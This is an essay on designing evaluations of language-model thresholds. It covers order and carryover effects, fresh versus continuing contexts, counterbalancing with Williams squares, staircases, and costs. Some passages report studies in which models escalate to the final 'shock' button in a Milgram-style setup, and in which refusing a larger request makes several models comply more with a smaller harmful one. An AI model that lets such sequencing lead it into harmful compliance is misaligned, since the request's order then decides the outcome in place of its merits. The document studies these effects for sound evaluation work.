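In the condition closest to Milgram's, LFM2-24B-A2B pressed the last button in 28 of 30 runs, gpt-oss-20B pressed it in 20, and six of the 11 models never pressed it. Kimi-K2.5 did not reach the last button in any condition.

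In one variation, the researchers removed the model's comments from the history and left only its choices. The average highest button across the 11 models rose from 7.0 to 8.1, and DeepSeek-V3 changed most, from 7.4 to 11.4. The earlier turns therefore affected the result, and the doubts recorded in them seem to have restrained some models.

In the other variation, the program inserted "PRESSED" as the model's answer at every odd-numbered button, and the average rose from 7.0 to 7.9. The rise could be carryover from the inserted answers, but the stopping rule could also explain it. A run ended only at the sixth refusal, and the model had half as many chances to refuse because the program answered for it at every other button. Suppose a model agrees to press 75% of the time at every button, regardless of the voltage or its earlier answers.

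| Rule | Chance of reaching the end |
|---|---|
| The first refusal ends the run | 3% |
| The sixth refusal ends the run | 77% |
| The sixth refusal ends the run, and the program makes every other press | 97% |

This model has no threshold and no carryover, yet its results range from almost complete refusal to almost complete obedience.

The program also discarded any reply in the wrong format and asked again. In the condition closest to Milgram's, gpt-oss-20B broke the format in 40% of its replies. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these replies were refusals, though they have not checked. If so, some refusals turned into presses because the model had to answer again. They propose another condition that hides the earlier actions from the model, which should reduce compliance if those actions cause it.

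Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described another replication in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. Agents based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi went all the way to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. When asked afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. They could therefore rank the levels by severity, but the ranking does not show which levels a model would refuse if it saw each one alone.

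### Small requests first, or large ones

Social psychologists have studied both escalating and de-escalating requests. In the *foot-in-the-door* effect, people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the *door-in-the-face* effect, people who refuse a large request become more likely to agree to a smaller one.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews the evidence that people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Meta-analyses find a much smaller effect, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15. One gives an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise an agreement rate of 50% to 59%. The effect depends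 on the same person making both requests without a delay between them, and an excessive first request can reverse it.

If the questions are requests of different sizes, the foot-in-the-door effect would make the model start refusing later in an ascending run, and the door-in-the-face effect would make it start agreeing earlier in a descending run. Both effects would raise the measured threshold, so they could cancel out when the two runs are compared. Only asking each question in a fresh context would reveal the error.

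Earlier studies have found that gradual escalation makes language models refuse less often. Jordan tested the opposite order on nine models, making each of 60 smaller requests ten times per condition. The model received the smaller request on its own, after a neutral question on the same topic, after refusing a larger version, or after refusing an unrelated request. The table shows how often the models complied in the first three conditions.

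| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

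After refusing the larger request, four models complied significantly more often than when asked directly, and three significantly less often. Asking one neutral question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points overall. This large position effect after only one turn changes how the last column should be read. A neutral question had almost the same effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro as the larger request, so the model's fall from 24.7% to 1.7% may not reflect persistence in refusing. Haiku 4.5 also complied less after the larger request than when asked directly, but much more than after a neutral question.

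Jordan measures the effect against the direct request, because using the neutral question as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models. The direct request is the right baseline for the total effect of the earlier turn. The neutral question helps separate the effect of that turn's content from the effect of having any earlier turn. It is an imperfect control here because it is on the same topic as the request, so it could itself change how the model treats the request.

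All nine models complied more often after refusing the larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, so the relation between the two requests mattered in addition to the refusal itself. But on requests from public benchmarks, no model became significantly more willing to comply after the larger request.

### An experiment that ran both orders

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested both sequences, although the answers were quantities rather than yes or no. Three models played a retailer deciding how many units to stock before knowing demand, and they received feedback after every round. Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 (high margin) or 9 (low margin). With demand spread evenly from 1 to 300, the best quantity to stock is 225 units at the high margin and 75 at the low one. The high-margin rounds came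 first in half of the design, and the low-margin rounds came first in the other half.

The study's scores measure how far the average order moved from mean demand toward the best order. Converted back into units, GPT-4o's scores give the following average orders.

| Sequence | High-margin order | Low-margin order |
|---|---|---|
| High margin first | 180 | 179 |
| Low margin first | 172 | 158 |

An evaluator who ran only the first sequence would have concluded that the margin had no effect on GPT-4o's answers. The second sequence shows a difference of 14 units, and comparing only the scenarios that came first gives 22.

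Running both sequences also makes it possible to separate position from carryover, if each effect is the same size in both scenarios. Let p be the change in an order from coming second, and c the pull toward the previous scenario. The high-margin order fell by 8 units when it came second, so p − c = −8. The low-margin order rose by 21, so p + c = 21. Solving these gives p of about 6.5 units and c of about 14.5. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 5 and 2, so most of its smaller order effect may come from position. These estimates are rough because each condition had only ten repetitions.

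Liu and colleagues argue for an order effect mainly from how the models changed their order quantities between rounds. GPT-4 moved its order toward the latest demand in 77.5% of early high-margin rounds and in 80.0% of early rounds after the switch to the low margin. The researchers interpret this as persistence from the first scenario, but a model that always reacts to demand the same way would produce similar figures.

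### When one direction is the right test

Running only ascending series is appropriate when the deployed system will receive only escalating cases, such as an assistant that decides whether to approve a contractor's requests for extra money during a project, each larger than the last. Carryover is then part of the behaviour the evaluator wants to predict, so removing it would make the test less realistic.

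The test has to match the deployment in its starting level, step size, number of turns, stopping rule and treatment of the conversation history. DeepSeek-V3 went four buttons further when its comments were missing, so a test with full transcripts could underestimate how far a model will go in a product that shortens them. If the product sometimes starts a new conversation partway through the project, the evaluator should test those starting points too.

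The evaluator should describe the whole procedure when reporting the result, for example "approved up to $40,000 after six rising requests". To claim that the escalation caused the approval, the evaluator also has to make the $40,000 request in a fresh context.

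## Fresh contexts or one continuing conversation

Repeating a question in a fresh context shows how much the earlier turns contributed to the verdict, but a fresh context isn't right for every evaluation. An evaluation can measure the model's verdict on a case alone, compared with other cases it can see, or after a realistic history. The same model can have a different threshold in each setting.

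### Three verdicts on the same case

Consider the case on the water ladder in which 50 people fall ill.

- A resident asks a chatbot whether the delay was acceptable. The chatbot sees one case, so fresh contexts are the right test. The threshold then doesn't depend on which other levels the evaluator wrote.
- A regulator's software receives nine incident reports together and flags the unacceptable ones. The model can compare them, so the test should show it a typical set.
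- A manager spends an hour discussing budgets and staffing with an assistant, then asks about the delay. The test should put a conversation of that kind before the case.

If an evaluator uses the set to predict the model's answer to the resident, adding a case with 5,000 victims might change the prediction, even though the resident would never see that case. Using fresh contexts to predict the regulator's results would leave out the comparison between reports. A ladder run is also a poor substitute for the manager's conversation because, although both are continuing conversations, few managers ask about nine versions of a delay that differ only in the number of victims.

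Earlier turns in a realistic conversation can greatly affect a model's answer. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 conversations between people and AI systems and had GPT-5.4 mini answer the final message with and without the earlier turns. In 44.7% of conversations, weighted to represent the source collections, a second model judged that the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do. Answers based on the full conversation also scored 0.49 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

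Summarizing the earlier turns in at most 160 words almost eliminated the gap in quality, but 30.8% of the answers differed materially from those based on the full conversation. An evaluator who replaces a long history with a summary may therefore get answers that are about as good but make different recommendations.

Both percentages probably include some sampling variation, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition. Many final messages also depended on earlier turns, while each case on the water ladder makes sense on its own. However, 31.0% of answers differed even in the group of conversations whose final message seemed least dependent on earlier turns.

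### The same outcomes rated alone, in sequence and together

The experiment on feelings about money by Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compared isolated and comparative ratings directly. Two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, rated 20 gains and 20 losses of between £0.20 and £12 on the scale from −50 to +50. There were three conditions, each with 30 simulated participants per model:

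1. Each outcome appeared alone in a separate prompt.
2. Each outcome appeared in a separate prompt that also listed the earlier questions and the model's answers.
3. All 40 outcomes appeared in one list, and the model rated them in a single response.

Marks and Vollberg fitted the curve v(x) = βx^ρ to the gains, and its mirror image to the losses. The variable x is the amount in pounds, β is the size of the rating at £1, and the exponent ρ determines how quickly the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, while if ρ is close to 0, the amount makes almost no difference.

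| Condition | Exponents for the two models | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | about 0.16 to 0.20 | rating rises by 12% to 15% |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | rating rises by 27% to 47% |
| All together | 0.87 to 0.98 | rating rises by 83% to 97% |

The largest amount was 60 times the smallest. According to the fitted curves, the models rated it about twice as high as the smallest when they saw each outcome alone, but 35 to 55 times as high when they saw the full list.

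The effect on a threshold depends on the rating an evaluator requires before counting a gain as "good". The fitted curves for kimi-k2.5 give the following thresholds.

| Condition | Gain rated 15 | Gain rated 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | £0.36 | £4.60 |
| Earlier ratings in view | £1.70 | £4.30 |
| All together | £3.40 | £5.80 |

Moving from isolated ratings to the full list makes the threshold more than nine times as high with a cutoff of 15, but only about a quarter higher with a cutoff of 25. Because the curve is flat, raising the cutoff from 15 to 25 multiplies the isolated threshold by about 13. So if a small change in wording shifts the standard a model uses for saying yes, its threshold in fresh contexts could change a lot.

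The format even changed whether kimi-k2.5 rated gains or losses more strongly. When it saw each outcome alone, its fitted rating at £1 was 3.1 points stronger for a gain than for a loss. When it saw the full list, the rating was 1.4 points stronger for a loss.

Comparison may not explain the whole increase in the exponents. The full list required a different response format, and producing 40 short ratings together could lead a model to spread them out. The condition with earlier ratings in view avoided this problem by keeping one rating per response, but it also made the prompts longer. A second study, about percentage changes in share prices, found the same pattern, with exponents of 0.26 to 0.43, 0.52 to 0.68 and 0.98 to 0.99. Only these two models completed all three conditions.

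### Whether the isolated or the comparative rating is the model's judgment

One clear advantage of the comparative rating is that it uses the quantity the evaluator varies. When gpt-4o-mini rated each outcome on its own, its exponents were 0.03 or less, so its fitted rating for a £12 gain was only about 13% higher than for a 20 pence gain. Such ratings are little use for learning how the model values different amounts. People also find some quantities hard to judge without something to compare them with.

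The models' choices also provide some support. When Marks and Vollberg had models choose between a gamble and a certain amount, five of the nine models in the main tests took the gamble in at least 94% of the trials where it was worth more on average. This choice always involves comparison, and the results are closer to what near-linear ratings would predict.

However, the ratings from the full list may not measure feelings about money. For 25 of the 30 simulated participants based on gpt-5-nano, the model repeated the amount as a whole number, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. It did this even though the prompt told it to treat each outcome as a separate scenario. Repeating the amounts produces an almost perfect straight line without any assessment of how good or bad each outcome would feel. Restating the same sums in another currency would show whether the ratings depend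 on the money's value or just the number.

Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct these valuations when asked, rather than retrieving them from a fixed internal scale. If so, neither rating is the model's one true judgment. The isolated rating is the better choice when an evaluator wants a threshold that does not depend on the other cases in the test, and the comparative rating is better when the application supplies the comparison, as the regulator's software does.

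An evaluator can check how much a comparative verdict depends on the other cases in the set by showing the model one list that ends at 500 victims and another that ends at 5,000. If the verdict on 50 victims changes, the model's threshold depends partly on the list.

### Related estimates in separate and joint calls

Comparison can also help a model keep its answers consistent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for the probabilities of related statements, either in separate calls or all in one. One of the study's 20 character sketches described a keen birdwatcher. The models estimated how likely he was to drive a truck for a living, and how likely he was to do that and also belong to a birdwatching club, which can't be more probable than driving a truck alone.

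Jhang subtracted the first probability from the second, so a positive result breaks the rule. For GPT-6.1 sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average result was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate calls than when the model saw the statements together. Jhang had set five points in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and all four differences were below that. For Sonnet and the higher Gemini setting, the average was negative even in separate calls, so their answers followed the rule on average.

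A later experiment used four other models and sets of three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The average error was 8.44 points when the models judged the options separately and 7.63 when they judged them together. After each set of answers was rescaled to add up to 100%, the errors were 6.96 for separate judgments and 7.40 for joint ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging the options separately was therefore about as accurate as judging them together, as long as the evaluator rescaled the answers afterwards.

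Seeing every level of the water ladder may likewise help a model keep its answers consistent. But a model can answer consistently wherever it places the threshold, so consistency is not evidence that the joint prompt produces the right threshold.

### Separating history from the sequence of questions

When a model's answers change during a conversation, the cause may be the earlier exchanges or the content of the later questions. An evaluator can separate the two by asking the same sequence of questions twice, once in a continuing conversation and once with a fresh context for each question.

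*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 sessions with continuing history to 100 with resets, using versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The models answered open questions about themselves, either as a therapy client or as the subject of an ordinary interview. Each answer was scored blind for how many of 11 themes it contained, such as training as punishment or fear of replacement.

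The first answers contained an average of 2.33 themes in both conditions. After that, the number rose by 0.044 per question in continuing conversations and fell by 0.037 per question in fresh ones. The model saw no earlier turns in the fresh conversations, so the fall must have happened because the later questions prompted fewer of these themes. The effect of history is the difference between the two trends, 0.081 themes per question (95% interval 0.044 to 0.118). An evaluator who saw only the continuing conversations would have estimated the effect at 0.044, which is almost half too low.

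Averaged over the whole session, answers in fresh contexts and continuing conversations differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.41. On the eleventh question, however, answers in fresh contexts contained 75.2% as many themes as those in continuing conversations. The difference on that question was 0.97 standard deviations for both ChatGPT and Grok, and a statistically uncertain 0.15 for Gemini.

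On a ladder, an evaluator should therefore report the difference between a run and fresh contexts level by level, not only as an average.

### Asking the model to forget

An easier option is to keep one conversation and tell the model to ignore what came before. Shnaidman (2026) tested this in *Reset Is Not Recovery* on multiple-choice questions, with seven open-weight models and two benchmarks, for 14 combinations. A simulated user pushed the same wrong answer over several turns, starting with a weak suggestion and ending with strong insistence. The user then asked the model to "reset the conversation" and answer from factual knowledge.

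This reset was only another message. The full history remained in the context, so the model still processed the wrong claims and its own replies to them. The measure of what remained is

Δ = P(wrong answer | history and reset) − P(wrong answer | clean context)

The average gap was 0.303. For example, a gap of this size would raise the probability of a wrong answer from 0.10 in a clean context to about 0.40. The gap was −0.007 after neutral histories, so conversation length does not explain the effect.

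Shnaidman also compared stronger remedies. A combination counted as recovered if its average gap was at most 0.025 in either direction and four other averages, including accuracy, were close to their clean values.

| Remedy | What happens to the earlier turns | Combinations recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Remain visible | 2 |
| User withdraws the wrong claim | Remain visible | 2 |
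| System instruction asks for a reset | Remain visible | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | Remain visible | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Summary replaces them | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts | Reconstruction replaces them | 12 |
| Removal of the pressure, or a fresh context | Disappear | 14 |

The last result is close to guaranteed, because the model then receives almost the same text as in the clean condition. Removing only part of the pressure was much less effective. In five combinations with large gaps, the average gap fell from 0.462 to 0.408 without the strongest turn, to 0.278 without the two strongest, and to 0.001 without any of the pressure.

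Carryover may be weaker on a ladder, since nobody presses the model for a particular answer. Contexts that contained the false answer without the same user pressure left smaller gaps, between 0.046 and 0.165. A reset can also work for some models. On one benchmark, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's probability of the wrong answer from 0.926 to 0.107, compared with 0.096 in a clean context. But the evaluator can check whether a reset worked only by collecting answers in fresh contexts, which makes the reset unnecessary.

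When Khadangi and colleagues told models partway through a session to answer the remaining questions afresh, the number of themes fell by 0.67 per answer, but the session totals were not clearly lower than in sessions without the instruction. The transcript was still visible to the models in these sessions too.

### Filler turns and hidden answers

Another option is to insert unrelated filler questions between the cases. Changing the topic weakens carryover, but every earlier case remains in the context. Shnaidman's neutral histories replaced the pressure rather than following it, so they do not show that filler would remove an existing effect. Filler can also affect answers itself, as the neutral question did in Jordan's experiment, so it is more useful as a control for position than as a remedy for carryover.

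Hiding the model's earlier answers goes further. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, split 48 maths problems into four to nine pieces of information and gave models one piece per turn. The model saw all the user's messages in both conditions, but saw its own replies in only one.

| Model | Solved with earlier replies visible | Solved with earlier replies hidden |
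|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The improvement for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Mistral's errors resembled habituation. When its earlier replies were visible, it tended to keep answering that it needed more information, even after it had received the last piece. It may have been following the pattern of those replies, although hiding them also shortened the context and changed the messages' positions.

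On the water ladder, hiding the answers would remove the string of yeses and the model's record of its own verdicts. The milder or more severe cases would remain visible, so anchoring and comparison could still affect the result. The method therefore works well for measuring what the answers contribute, but it doesn't produce a verdict on the case in isolation.

When another model scores longer answers, the earlier replies can distract that model too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used GPT-5 to compare answers written with and without the earlier replies in view. To address this problem, the experiment included a second version in which the judge saw only the user's earlier messages. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the problem.

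Repeating a question at the same point in a conversation won't reveal whether the history has distorted the answer. In a second experiment, Şenol had models keep track of changing quantities, such as stock in a warehouse, for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the difficulty stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on repeated answers, worded them more similarly as accuracy fell. Replacing the transcript with an exact summary of the current quantities kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. That summary came from a program with access to the correct quantities, and an evaluator of moral or policy verdicts has no equivalent.

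### What each arrangement costs

*AMEL* describes saving tokens as a common reason for judging many cases in one conversation. Without caching, however, one conversation uses more input tokens than a fresh context for each case. Let R be the number of tokens in the instructions, t the number in each case, and n the number of cases. If the answers are short enough to ignore, the total input tokens are as follows.

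| Arrangement | Input tokens without caching | Example with n = 9, R = 400, t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | n(R + t) | 4,500 |
| One conversation | nR + tn(n + 1)/2 | 8,100 |
| One batch prompt | R + nt | 1,300 |

In a nine-case conversation, the model reads the first case nine times, the second eight times, and so on. For n cases of t tokens each, a conversation uses tn(n − 1)/2 more input tokens than fresh contexts, so the extra input grows with the square of the number of cases. With 18 levels, fresh contexts would use 9,000 tokens and one conversation 24,300. If the model explains each verdict, it has to reread the explanations too. A single batch prompt is the only option that uses less input than fresh contexts.

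Caching changes the price of repeated text. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins in exactly the same way. Let c be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price, and ignore any charge for storing it. If fresh contexts can reuse the instructions, the costs are

fresh contexts: R + nt + c(n − 1)R

one conversation: R + nt + c[(n − 1)R + tn(n − 1)/2]

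If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the example costs the equivalent of 1,620 full-price tokens in fresh contexts and 1,980 in one conversation. The batch still costs 1,300. Fresh contexts are therefore still cheaper than one conversation, but caching makes the difference much smaller.

The conversation would be cheaper, however, if the provider cached it but not the instructions in the fresh contexts, for example because they are too short to qualify. The fresh contexts would then still cost 4,500. An evaluator should check the provider's caching rules and put the shared instructions before the case so that every request starts with the same text.

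Collecting more answers near the threshold also takes fewer tokens with fresh contexts. Without caching, another answer at level 6 takes 500 input tokens in a fresh context, while repeating an ascending run up to level 6 takes 4,500. Fresh contexts can also run at the same time, whereas each turn in an ascending run has to wait for the previous answer.

The batch costs less to run, but the verdicts it produces are relative to the whole set. The nine verdicts also come from a single response and may influence one another. They therefore count as one observation when estimating uncertainty, and the evaluator still needs to run the batch repeatedly.

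## Choosing the order of the prompts

The order of the calls can't affect the answers when each case has a fresh context. Order matters when several cases share a conversation, because every case after the first then follows earlier questions and answers. Reordering the cases can't remove this history, but it lets the evaluator choose which histories occur and how often.

### Random order of fixed levels

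In a shared context, an evaluator can apply the method of constant stimuli as follows.

1. Choose levels on both sides of the threshold, using answers from fresh contexts.
2. Shuffle the levels separately for each conversation, and save each order.
3. Present one level per turn and record the answer.
4. Calculate the share of yeses at each level across all the conversations, and fit a psychometric function.

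Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues (2020) write in *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* that random order reduces habituation in people and stops them from predicting the next trial, but needs more trials than other methods. In a shuffled conversation, a model has no steady progression from which to infer that a change is due. Random order therefore removes systematic direction but not carryover, because each answer still follows some other case and answer.

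Suppose a yes adds 1 to the log-odds that the next answer is yes, and a no subtracts 1. With the curve from the water ladder (α = 5.5, β = 0.5), the probability of a yes at level 5 is 0.73 in a fresh context, 0.88 after a yes and 0.50 after a no. If yeses and noes precede each level equally often, the average probability is 0.69 at level 5. At level 6 it is 0.31, compared with 0.27 in a fresh context. The threshold stays at 5.5 and the curve becomes only slightly flatter, although each answer strongly affects the next.

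The effects cancel less well when the threshold lies near one end of the ladder. If a model accepts only levels 1 and 2, most of the answers in its context are "no". Cornsweet (1962) notes in *The staircase-method in psychophysics* that serial effects usually pull the point at which people judge two stimuli equal toward the middle of the set they are shown. If models behave the same way, two models tested on the same shuffled ladder will look more alike than they are. Mixed orders can also bias answers. In *AMEL*, interleaved items moved answers further from their fresh-context values than sorted items did.

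An experiment on human vision found carryover even in random order. In *Randomized stimuli and the non-independence of successive responses at the visual threshold*, Verplanck and Blough showed four students flashes at five brightnesses, plus blanks, for eight days. Each brightness followed itself and every other brightness ten times a day. The students still tended to repeat their answers, and in 19 of 20 comparisons a yes was more common after a yes than after a no. The brightness of the previous flash made little difference on its own, and Verplanck and Blough attributed most of the repetition to slow changes in the students' sensitivity. The swings in leniency that Li and Ding found between batches of proposals could produce a similar pattern in models.

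Shuffling the levels once and reusing that order in every conversation loses most of the benefit. If the order is 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8, 5, level 6 always follows the mildest case and level 5 always follows one of the most severe. A contrast effect would make level 6 look worse than it does alone and level 5 look better, so the curve would be too steep however many conversations the evaluator ran. Verplanck and Blough used one random series on all eight days. The series balanced the immediate neighbours, but the longer history before each flash was the same every day.

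### Equal numbers of ascending and descending runs

Using equal numbers of full ascending and descending runs measures the direction gap and also gives every level the same average position. With nine levels, level k comes in position k on the way up and position 10 − k on the way down, so its average position is 5. A model that becomes stricter by the same amount with each turn will then be equally strict, on average, at every level.

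An effect limited to the opening question does not cancel out in this way, because only levels 1 and 9 come first. These orders also don't balance which levels follow each other. Level 6, for example, only follows level 5 or level 7.

Shuffled conversations may not reveal the direction gap, even if we select the turns in which a level happens to follow the one just below or above it. The gap may need several steps in the same direction, which only a real run provides. Verplanck and Blough tried this kind of selection with their flashes and found no systematic difference between the "ascending" and "descending" thresholds, although series in brightness order had produced one in Verplanck and Cotton's experiments. Verplanck and Blough concluded that dependence on the previous trial alone did not explain the earlier difference.

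### Latin squares and Williams squares

A Latin square is a set of n orders of n levels in which each level takes each position once. The easiest way to build one is to start with the levels in sequence and move the first level to the end for each new order. With four levels, this gives 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 1, 3 4 1 2 and 4 1 2 3.

This balances position but is a poor choice for a ladder. Level 2 follows level 1 in three of the four orders and never follows level 3 or 4. With nine levels, 64 of the 72 transitions go up by exactly one level, so the square consists almost entirely of ascending runs.

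A Williams square also balances the neighbours. For an even number of levels, the steps are:

1. Write the first order by alternating between the low and high ends of the ladder: 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on. For four levels, this is 1 2 4 3.
2. Add 1 to every entry to get the next order, replacing n + 1 with 1.
3. Repeat until there are n orders.
4. Use each order in the same number of conversations.

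For four levels, the result is:

| Order | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1→2, 2→4, 4→3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3→4, 4→2, 2→1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4→1, 1→3, 3→2 |

Each column contains all four levels, so each level takes each position once. The last column contains all 12 ordered pairs of different levels, each exactly once. This works because the steps in the first order are +1, +2 and −1. The levels wrap around after 4, so −1 is the same as +3, and the order uses each possible step once. Adding 1 to every level gives the next order, which has the same steps, so across the four orders each step starts from every level once.

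With an odd number of levels, balancing for the preceding treatment takes two squares, or 2n orders, as Williams (1949) showed in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. The water ladder therefore needs 18 orders. The evaluator can build nine orders from 1 2 9 3 8 4 7 5 6 and write each one backward to get the other nine. Each level then comes immediately after every other level twice. The `williams` function described in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* also generates these designs.

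The next table compares the designs over 18 conversations by what happens to level 6.

| Design | Case just before level 6 | Position of level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One random order, reused | The same case every time | The same every time |
| A new random order each time | Each other level about twice, unevenly | Each position about twice, unevenly |
| Nine ascending and nine descending runs | Level 5 nine times, level 7 nine times | Sixth nine times, fourth nine times |
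| Simple Latin square, used twice | Level 5 sixteen times, none twice | Each position twice |
| Williams design | Each other level twice, none twice | Each position twice |

#### What a Williams square leaves unbalanced

The design balances which case precedes each level, but not which answer does, because the answers depend on the model. Suppose the model always answers yes to levels 1 to 5 and no to the rest. Over the 18 orders, level 5 follows a yes eight times and a no eight times, but level 6 follows a yes ten times and a no six times. If the model answers yes only to levels 1 and 2, level 2 follows a yes twice and a no 14 times. Any tendency to repeat or alternate answers will then shift the threshold, even though the cases are balanced.

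Longer histories are not balanced either. In the four-level square, level 3 never comes two places after level 1, and level 4 never comes two places after level 2. Williams gave a larger design that balances any number of preceding treatments, provided their effects simply add up. It needs n(n − 1) orders and works when n is a prime or a power of a prime. Nine is a power of three, so the water ladder would need 72 conversations, or 648 answers. That may be worthwhile for judges like Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts on proposals depended on the previous three.

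### Staircases

A staircase uses each answer to choose the next level, so most of the questions fall near the threshold. Cornsweet describes the procedure for faint clicks. On the water ladder, where yes becomes less likely with each level, the staircase works as follows.

1. Start at a level close to the likely threshold.
2. After a yes, go up one level. After a no, go down one level.
3. Ignore the answers up to a set number of reversals (points where the answer changes), because they depend on where the staircase started.
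4. Continue for a fixed number of answers, and average the levels presented.

Cornsweet recommends steps that produce no more than two to four identical answers before a reversal. If the steps are much larger, the answers alternate and the result becomes insensitive to small changes in the threshold. The same would happen with a saturated model on the water ladder. The questions would move back and forth between levels 5 and 6, showing only that the threshold lies between them.

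The basic rule settles around the level where yes and no are equally likely. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) presents rules for finding levels where the probability of a yes, p, is different. If the staircase goes up only after two yeses in a row at the same level but goes down after any no, it settles around the level where p² = ½, so p is 70.7%. Requiring four yeses gives p⁴ = ½, so p is 84.1%. *Adaptive Psychophysical Methods* (Tan and Pizlo) lists both rules. These rules suit an evaluator who wants to know how much harm a model accepts reliably instead of half the time.

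#### Why a staircase is risky in a shared context

In a shared context, the earlier answers remain visible to the model and also determine the later prompts. The model gets a more severe case after every yes and a milder one after every no, so the evaluator can't separate the effect of the previous answer from the effect of the change in severity. Two models will also get different series of cases, which makes their thresholds harder to compare.

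A staircase can produce a threshold that looks precise but measures nothing. If a model alternates between yes and no regardless of the case, a staircase that starts at level 3 moves between levels 3 and 4 and gives a threshold of 3.5. One that starts at level 7 gives 7.5 just as regularly. Cornsweet made a similar point about people, who could close their eyes during a single staircase and still produce plausible data.

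As a remedy, Cornsweet proposed running two staircases at once, one starting low and the other high, and choosing at random which one supplies the next case. Each staircase adjusts only to the answers to its own cases. The alternating model can no longer hold either staircase steady, because each gets an unpredictable mix of yeses and noes and moves up and down the ladder. If the two staircases meet and stay together, the observer must be responding to the stimulus. For a language model, this would show that the number of victims affects the verdict, but the threshold could still include carryover, since every earlier case and answer remains in the context.

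Running the staircase in fresh contexts removes the problem. The evaluator's program tracks the answers and sends each new case in its own conversation. Cornsweet points out that the usual statistics for staircases assume independent answers, and that people's answers are not always independent. A model's answers in fresh contexts are independent as long as the model stays the same.

A staircase saves the most effort on a long ladder, such as one with prices from $1 to $100,000. Fixed levels have to cover a wide range, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare's manual, answers far from the threshold add little. For visual thresholds, Cornsweet suggests steps of 50% until the third reversal and 10% after that, and considers 20 to 25 trials enough for a fairly reliable result. The saving is small on a ladder of nine levels. Each call in a staircase also has to wait for the previous answer, while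 fixed levels can run in parallel.

### How balanced orders can hide an order effect

Balancing two orders cancels their biases in the average, but a strong order effect can then look like indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) showed this with the order of answer options. The researchers gave each of nine models 18 dilemmas with two defensible options, labelled A and B. They asked for 40 answers per dilemma and swapped the labels in half of them.

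On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws under each of two labellings. B stood for a different option in each labelling, so each option's pooled score was 50%, the same as for a model with perfectly balanced views. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same option in 93% of draws.

Won and colleagues call this behaviour *position lock*. To see how common it was, they counted the dilemmas in which a model's majority letter was the same under both labellings. Some matches occur by chance. With 20 draws per labelling, an undecided model has a 41.2% chance of a majority for A, the same chance for B, and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The probability of the same majority twice is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so about six matches are expected in 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 18 matches and Opus 4.8 had 11, both clearly more than expected. Sonnet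 5 had nine, which could be chance.

The study also used an index of how decisively each model chose, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for complete agreement. With reasoning off, Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 through a subscription command-line client and 0.66 through Anthropic's API. DeepSeek rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when a different connection allowed it to reason. An auditor who saw only the lower scores might have called both models neutral. Won and colleagues treat the higher scores only as evidence that the lower ones were uninterpretable, not as the models' true values.

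Ascending and descending runs can produce the same illusion. Suppose a model sticks with its previous answer for two levels too long, so that its threshold is 7.5 in ascending runs and 3.5 in descending runs.

| Levels | Yes in ascending runs | Yes in descending runs | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
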